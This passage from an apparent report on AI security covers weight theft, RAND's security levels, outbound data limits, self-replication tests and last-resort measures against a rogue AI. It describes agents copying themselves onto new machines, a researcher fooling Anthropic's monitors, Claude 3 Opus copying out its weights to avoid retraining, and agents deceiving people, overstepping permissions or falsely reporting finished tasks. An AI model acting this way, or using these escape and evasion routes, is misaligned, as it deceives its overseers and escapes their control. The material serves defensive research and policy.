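Slow covert channels therefore threaten keys and short messages far more than whole models, while ordinary network paths and portable drives threaten both. An employee who carried out one full 64-gigabyte USB drive a day would have the whole terabyte in 16 days. Compressing the weights reduces the time needed to steal them, as the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests.

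### RAND's attack vectors

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies, government specialists and experts on insider threats. They used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, which are ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. The study covers only theft, not sabotage, misuse through ordinary customer accounts, or what to do once a thief has the weights.

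The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, from stolen passwords to military takeover. Fifteen of them involve buildings, suppliers or people, such as break-ins, tampered equipment, bribery and extortion. Disconnecting a network does not stop any of these. Another three cover eavesdropping, side channels and ways into air-gapped networks. RAND concludes that strong protection against one category doesn't make up for weak protection against another, because a thief needs only one route that works.

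The experts also estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each vector in a single operation against an average technology company. They judged that eight of the vectors were probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. The scores are a rough midpoint of the experts' opinions, not measurements. The experts mostly agreed about less capable attackers but disagreed much more about states, and their answers on side channels varied especially widely.

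### Five security levels

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker that a system should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant staff only, with a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encryption, and storage on servers only |
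| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores on dedicated machines; staff use interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A physically separate store, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that can run the model but cannot release its weights |

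At SL4, guards and electronic systems monitor every entrance, so one or two people cannot reach the machines without further approval. Phones, laptops and USB sticks must stay outside. Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts, which would also block the ultrasound channel that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. SL5 adds armed guards, frequent inspections for drill holes and swapped cables, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, and a ban on working on the system alone.

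The demands on staff rise too. SL3 lets no more than 50 people directly access the weights on an isolated network, and no more than 20 copy them. SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 and vetting like that for Americans who handle nuclear weapons. At SL5, senior officials get physical protection against threats and extortion. If staff lose an encryption key, nobody can recover the data it protects. If an isolated system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it without connecting an outside device.

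In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about whether the top levels were right. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Unlike the theorem about the seL4 kernel, a security level is therefore an informed estimate of how hard theft would be, so an organisation could carry out every measure on the list and still have its weights stolen.

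### Limits on outbound data

Limiting how much data can leave a data centre comes closer to a guarantee. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have taken more than that, whatever method they used. The limit holds against an unknown software flaw, a bribed engineer or the model itself, as long as it covers every route and the thief cannot switch it off. RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce it at SL4, for example through cables with limited capacity.

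RAND suggests a different limit on outgoing data at each of the top three security levels. At SL3, the total output from researchers running their own code on the weights might be limited to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, all output over continuous connections might be limited to 5 per cent a year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means, including drives and paper. For a one-terabyte model, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 years at SL3, 20 years at SL4 and 20 months at SL5.

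SL5 keeps the SL4 limits on network connections and requires several people to approve anything that leaves, even though its own figure looks like the weakest of the three. That figure is also a fixed amount, so it becomes the stricter limit for models larger than 12 terabytes. RAND acknowledges that setting the SL4 threshold accurately needs more research.

Some of its examples exceed its own limits. It suggests at most 50 accounts for approved researchers, each allowed one gigabyte of output a month. If every account used its full allowance, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, which is 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model when the limit is 1 per cent. An operator has to set the total first and then divide it among the users.

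A low limit also gives staff time to notice a theft. In Mandiant's 2024 data, intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days. At the SL4 limit, an intruder who copied data for 11 days would have about 0.15 per cent of a one-terabyte model. Over an unrestricted gigabit connection, the same intruder could copy the whole model more than 100 times. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining outbound limits with strong identity checks and rapid cancellation of access. It also suggests letting the model's server send messages only in reply to incoming requests.

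These limits do very little to protect small secrets or prevent harmful actions, because both require sending very little data. The SL4 allowance for a one-terabyte model averages about 12,700 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about a fiftieth of a second.

### What developers have put in place

Anthropic introduced its first outbound limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The bandwidth controls, which the company called preliminary, detect and block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expected to eventually set the limits so low that it would be very hard to steal the weights before someone noticed. The controls are meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

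By August 2026 Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It now treats both theft and its own models hacking their way out as risks. OpenAI moved its research model to restricted storage only after the July attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders can only estimate what level the companies have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them broadly at SL3, which would make them hard targets for criminals but not for a determined state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that current standards don't define weights as critical data, so laboratories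 and data-centre operators either treat their buildings like ordinary ones or improvise.

### A draft standard for the fifth level

Thiergart also co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose technical work involves engineers from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. The group published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The group assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

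The draft places model development and training on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that hold the most capable models and run only approved, signed code. Each enclave is confined to one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. AI models that design experiments can run inside an enclave, while the experiments run outside it. To move more data than the limit allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives.

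Thiergart and colleagues state that the hardware limit assumes the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. If a small model became dangerous enough to need this protection, or research required huge outputs, the limit would either let the weights out or stop the work. The limit may also make it impossible to train one model across several buildings, because that normally involves constantly sending large amounts of data between them.

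The isolated network can also span several sites, joined by encrypted links that are each protected by two devices from different suppliers. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state. Carrying drives between sites avoids that risk, but malware has repeatedly crossed air gaps on drives. Encryption keeps the contents of a lost drive secret, but it does not prevent the drive from carrying malware.

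The draft treats a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers', as a kind of insider. It does not yet include measures specific to this threat, but many of its defences against spies would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Thiergart does not believe any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but argues that strong containment would allow time to find better solutions.

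Even a perfect enclave would protect only the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, lists 44 ways to steal the know-how behind a model, meaning the methods that make training cheaper or the result more capable. An engineer can leave with a good idea in memory, and colleagues can give it away in conversation. Someone who takes this know-how still needs computers and data to train a model, but may avoid years of research.

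### Insiders, suppliers and keys

The people who are allowed near the weights remain a risk however well the network is isolated. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, gave an example in an interview for Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose 50 employees can each read the weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure of every one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is

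0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the chance of at least one leak is about 64 per cent. With 20 employees it falls to about 33 per cent.

Requiring two people to act together lowers the risk considerably. With 50 employees, the chance that at least two are willing to steal the weights is about 26 per cent, and with 20 it is about 6 per cent. The real danger could be lower, because two willing thieves would also have to find each other, or higher, because a bribe or a political cause may win over several colleagues at once. The 98 per cent is Nevo's illustration, not a measured rate. The calculation does explain why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access into the low tens, although others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

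Thiergart and colleagues would allow people unescorted access to secure areas only after the strictest vetting, and only in pairs. They aren't sure private vetting can be good enough against a state. A company can check references and interview acquaintances, but it lacks a government's legal powers and secret intelligence.

An attacker can get in through a supplier even if the customer does nothing unusual. In an attack that began in 2019, hackers added a backdoor to updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for further attacks, according to Rodriguez and Harris. An isolated network needs updates too. Malware that arrives in one still has to send the weights out, so outbound limits still help unless the supplier's equipment enforces them. A change made to a chip during manufacture could bypass every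 other protection, and it is difficult to inspect finished chips for such changes.

Contractors raise a similar problem. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through human-feedback platforms, and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. They could use the models but not download the weights. Even so, when a company relies on vendors to vet people, its screening is only as strict as that of the least careful vendor.

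Companies also keep multiple legitimate copies of a model's weights, including backups and earlier checkpoints. Training, research and customer service may each need their own copy. Isolating the main store does not protect the other copies, which can be hard to track down, as OpenAI found with the last checkpoint of its research model's family.

Encrypting the copies helps only while the key stays secret. A thief who has taken an encrypted backup from a less secure site needs only the key to get the whole model, and a covert channel carrying only 10 bits per second could leak that key from an isolated machine in 26 seconds. Replacing the key and re-encrypting the owner's files protects those files, but the old key still opens the stolen backup. At SL4, RAND therefore wants keys created and kept only inside protected hardware.

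### Models that serve customers

A company cannot fully isolate a model while selling access to it, because customers' questions have to get in and the answers have to get out. The strictest limits on output are also far too low for a large commercial service. A hypothetical service that writes 1,000 words a day for each of 10 million customers, at about six bytes a word, sends out 60 gigabytes a day. The SL4 limit would let a one-terabyte model send 50 gigabytes a year, which this service would use up in 20 hours.

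This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about outbound limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. The effect on users depends largely on the model's job. A research model that returns short results can work under a limit that would shut down a popular chatbot.

Engineers have proposed ways to serve customers from a more isolated model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests putting a weaker model between the customer and the strongest one. The weaker model would write the full reply, and the strongest would answer only narrow questions, in very few bits. RAND's alternative for SL5 is a sealed device that can run and adjust a model but has no way to release its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and in 2025 Thiergart still listed whether a laboratory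 could run models for users at all under SL5 as an open question.

Whatever the security design, customers receive the model's answers and can use them to train another model, which developers call distillation. This doesn't require access to the original model's machine, so air gaps and armed guards don't prevent it. Limits on outbound data don't solve the problem either. Ten gigabytes would be 1 per cent of a one-terabyte model's weights, but as text it is about 1.7 billion words of answers, which could be valuable training material.

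The resulting imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that a model's refusals might make dangerous abilities harder to reproduce this way, since the imitator would have few examples to learn from. It also warns that outsiders can work out approximate weights or details of a model's design from its answers over time. If these threats prove realistic, it recommends detecting the attempts and limiting or refusing access. To do that, a company again has to judge behaviour instead of counting bytes, because it must tell heavy customers from imitators.

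### Whether the strictest isolation is worth its cost

The usual objection to SL5 is that no company would accept it, because staff could not move data freely, fix a broken machine remotely or install a new software package the same day. Thiergart supports SL5 but concedes that extreme separation of teams would reduce productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Even Anthropic's security effort in 2026, which aimed at less than full isolation, diverted about 150 product engineers and paused most new features.

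Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them. Companies have weak reasons to pay for them, because a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind, and other people would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

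These costs are a good argument against isolating every model, but a much weaker one against isolating a model that never serves customers. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where a model would earn more through that work than through sales. The OpenAI research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was also for internal use only, so stricter isolation would have slowed the company's research without losing it any customers.

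Nevo recommends building the tools and facilities now, without requiring every developer to use them, so that they are ready if a particular model needs them. But a developer may discover how dangerous a model is only after training it on an ordinary network. Even if the task force achieves its aim, activating SL5 would take up to six months, and an unrestricted gigabit connection can transfer a terabyte in 2.2 hours. Nevo's proposed pilot facilities could take in such a model sooner, but moving it there would not rule out earlier copying. Developers would therefore have to decide which models to isolate before training begins, based on forecasts of their abilities, and accept that some of the expense will prove unnecessary.

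For other models, keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and limiting outbound data would remove much of the risk at far lower cost. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the current path laboratories probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Laboratories may have only those cheaper measures in place by then.

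### After a copy has left

Cutting the connection during a theft can still save most of a model. If staff disconnect a gigabit link after one hour, the thief has at most 450 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model. That part may still be useful to the thief. After two hours and 14 minutes, the whole model could have been copied, and disconnecting the link would no longer prevent the theft.

A complete copy of a model's weights works without the original and needs only suitable computers and someone able to set it up. The owner's monitoring does not cover the copy, and the thief can train away its refusals, as Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris. Moving the original to an isolated building does not affect the copy. By 2024 at least one leading model had leaked and could not be recovered, and RAND thought a second arguably had too.

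Disconnecting the original would not stop a copied model from trying to keep itself running without human help, though whether it could succeed is a separate question. Isolation may still be worthwhile after a theft, because it can prevent a second one and protect newer versions. If the owner destroyed the original, the thief might be left with the only working copy.

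## Tests and expert assessments: whether an AI could keep running elsewhere

An AI that kept running elsewhere after its original hardware was isolated would be harder to deal with than a scheduled job or a stolen password, because it could react to the clean-up. The software that carries out an agent's commands would still need a model to direct it, either a copy of the weights on another machine or a model that a company hosts and the software reaches over the internet. A hosted model would be less reliable for the AI, because the company can close the account once it knows which one the software is using.

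A copy of the weights needs chips with enough memory for as long as it runs, so the agent would need money to rent them or access to someone else's machines. It would also have to keep the machines' owners from removing it. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, lists much the same requirements as four abilities: obtaining the weights, copying itself onto new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence. Persistence means keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

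### RepliBench

According to the abstract of its paper *RepliBench*, AISI divided the four abilities into 20 families of tasks, 86 tasks in all. In one family, the agent had to open an account with a cloud provider. In others, it had to copy weights off a protected server or pass an identity check. Everything ran in a sandbox, and AISI simulated outside services, such as payment companies and cloud providers, where possible. No model had to carry out the whole sequence.

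The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a score of 50 per cent requires only

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5,

which gives a *p* of about 6.7 per cent. Ten attempts may be affordable when an agent is trying to rent a server. They are less so when it is trying to get past a guarded store of weights, because a failed attempt may alert the guards.

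Models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as a cloud provider's website, and persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity checks completely, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past realistic protections for model weights. Some failures may understate the models' abilities, since models sometimes noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or reported finishing a task they had never started.

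AISI designed the benchmark to provide evidence that a model can't replicate on its own. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that on 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto machines and staying there. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent must complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If four steps each had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an agent would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

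### Copying a model from machine to machine

A newer study from Palisade Research combined some of these steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a machine that held a model's weights and told them to break into a second machine and start a working copy there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The study left out runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column of the table includes them.

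| Model directing the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies, refusals excluded | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
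| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' machines, so these agents had no access to their own weights and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up a different model. If Anthropic had then cut off Opus 4.6, the weaker Qwen model would have kept running on the second machine.

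In some runs, agents downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A developer's protections against theft can keep its own weights from being copied elsewhere, but they don't prevent an agent from using a model that anyone can download.

Refusals are weak protection too. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times in the main test, but it did so inconsistently and stopped refusing under some rewordings of the request. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can also retrain it not to refuse.

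In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States. Each copy then attacked the next machine, and the chain continued to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the experimenters stopped it after the third copy. A single run doesn't show how often this would work. In laboratory trials with the larger Qwen3.5 model, again excluding refusals, 9 per cent of attempts by a first-generation copy succeeded, as did 6 per cent by a second-generation copy.

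The conditions were easy. Each target had none of the usual defences and a single simple flaw, through which the agent could find a working password. The prompt named the target, which already had suitable chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think that finding machines like this on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to real self-replication, but they did not test that step. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the results provide almost no evidence about persistence. However, the study predates Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so current models could exceed its best success rate.

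These agents were instructed to replicate, and there is less evidence that a model would do so unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by December 2025. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5 per cent without those documents. None of the reports on the Hugging Face attack describes such an attempt.

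### METR's assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. These agents would not have to leave the company's own machines. The company could switch them off if it knew where they were, so their ability to keep running depends largely on whether they can hide.

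METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Some of the evidence on the agents' capabilities came from benchmarks and from eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to break into METR's own systems. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting an opponent's actions. A rogue deployment would need all three to survive a search.

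On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the tasks or seem to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

To test opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Models at the time did their hardest thinking in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR expected them to find the monitors very hard to beat. The PyPI attack weakens this argument somewhat, because this kind of monitor would have missed it.

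METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The events at OpenAI in July fit its earlier judgement reasonably well, because agents there went unnoticed for days but did not survive the shutdown of 19 July. They had no copies elsewhere, so this case was easier to contain than the one that worries METR.

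The assessment was a pilot, and METR acknowledges its weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. Companies could redact non-public details, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the result, and it admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its choices. These conditions could have hidden differences between the companies, but METR stands by its overall conclusion.

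Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a later assessment covering only that company, first claims in its case on misalignment that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues, separately for reversible and irreversible threats, that the company would probably mitigate catastrophic harm. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

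METR reviewed that part of the report in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their agreement mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence. An assurance that rests mainly on the models' limited abilities has to be renewed with every stronger model.

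The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

### Last resorts after an AI has spread

If copies had spread around the world, no single company could switch them off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do alone and quickly in that situation. It assumes the AI can function without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe. The paper does not cover local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, though Vermeer suggests that such measures would probably work better than the options studied whenever authorities know where the copies are.

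One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that could disable electronics. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment in that area would fail. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the pulse's field strength to a tenth, and large computing centres may also be well shielded.

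The pulse would more reliably damage electricity grids. That might cut off the AI's power, but people would need the same grids to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could hold at once.

Shutting down the internet would aim to stop an AI's copies from spreading further and coordinating with each other. The internet has few central points of failure, and many organisations, a lot of them outside the United States, control how its traffic is routed. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically cut every connection, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables,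 satellites and a large amount of private cabling.

A shutdown would also interrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. It would leave every existing copy running on its own machine, and the people trying to find those copies would have to work without the internet. They could no longer delete copies remotely, as French and American authorities did with PlugX.

The remaining option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two designs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would enter infected systems and remove it. The hunter would have to be capable enough to win and still remain under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict, because restraints that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. A built-in off switch for the vermin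 would help people recover afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first.

Defenders would have an advantage in computing power, because they could give the hunter AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on capacity stolen from scattered machines. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. The paper concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning much more important.

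### Preparing for an emergency

Vermeer's main practical recommendation is that governments and companies agree on their roles before a crisis. Vermeer considers unilateral measures because there would be no time during a crisis to negotiate cooperation from scratch. With prior agreement, governments and companies could respond locally in many places at once, causing far less damage than a global shutdown would.

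RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state might start a conflict while the agents kept operating.

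In July 2026, a shared channel for reporting suspicious agent activity might have connected Hugging Face with OpenAI days earlier. Legal authority also matters. Most of the countries that asked for records of their PlugX infections never went ahead with the clean-up, and a rogue AI could keep running in any country that did nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless given autonomous replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether it releases a model. Both companies may still prepare for the danger in other ways, but these policies would no longer automatically require them to do so if a model passed a replication test.

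### Whether enough copies would survive

METR's finding from early 2026 supports the view that people would find and remove the copies, at least while agents remain poor at hiding. Air and colleagues take the opposite view of a later stage, arguing that once agents leave their original machines and start replicating, there is "no single off switch" for the growing number of copies, which nobody owns.

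A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose each copy makes *b* new copies a day and lasts *T* days before somebody removes it. The average number of new copies it makes in its lifetime is then

*R* = *bT*.

If *R* is below 1, the copies die out. If it is above 1, their number tends to grow until they run short of machines.

In the laboratory, copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of the runs it did not refuse. At one attempt an hour, each copy would make eight new copies a day. Air and colleagues compare this speed with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. If a copy lasted ten days on average, it would make 80 more, giving an *R* of 80. But if suitable machines were so scarce that each copy could take over only one a month, *R* would be about a third, and the copies would disappear even if detection still took ten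 days.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many reachable, poorly defended machines can run a capable model. Air and colleagues accept that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have the right chips today, but they expect the number to rise and the models to shrink. The two smaller Qwen3.6 models they tested would already fit on high-end consumer graphics cards. Home computers far outnumber data centres, and nobody watches their traffic. The tests on laboratory targets did not show whether a model of that size could plan well enough to evade a determined search, which remains an open question.

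The two sides also differ on how quickly owners would notice. A copy has to move a lot of data, 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model, and then keep expensive chips busy. This would stand out at an ordinary office. At a university or an AI company, large model files and busy chips are routine, and the copies in Air and colleagues' runs differed in how they arrived and were set up, so a search for one pattern would miss some of them. If owners noticed within a day, *R* in the laboratory example would fall from 80 to 8, so faster detection would not be enough unless machines were also hard to find.

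Human helpers could make either forecast wrong. RepliBench's abstract notes that autonomous replication could emerge soon if models improved where they are weak or had human assistance, and an accomplice could pass the identity check and pay for the server. Emotet came back after a thorough clean-up because people wanted it back. An agent with willing hosts would hardly need to break into anything, and removing it would be a job for the police and the courts.

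Some of the dispute is about what counts as survival. A file of weights on a forgotten disk could last for years, because it uses no electricity and gives no sign of its presence, but it does nothing until a person or program starts it. Deleting every such file may well be impossible. Preventing these files from running, or from doing much harm if they do, is a more modest goal.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that defenders are better placed than fatalists assume, since even a superintelligent AI would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. This is compatible with Vermeer's pessimism about last resorts, because it concerns defences that people build beforehand. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to that work, points out that such defences, if they succeeded, would also protect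 against people who deliberately used a powerful AI to do harm. The reply is less confident that they can be built. If power grids, banks and water systems could withstand an attack by a capable AI, a few surviving copies would be a matter for law enforcement, but otherwise even one copy with access to enough computing power might be too dangerous to leave running.
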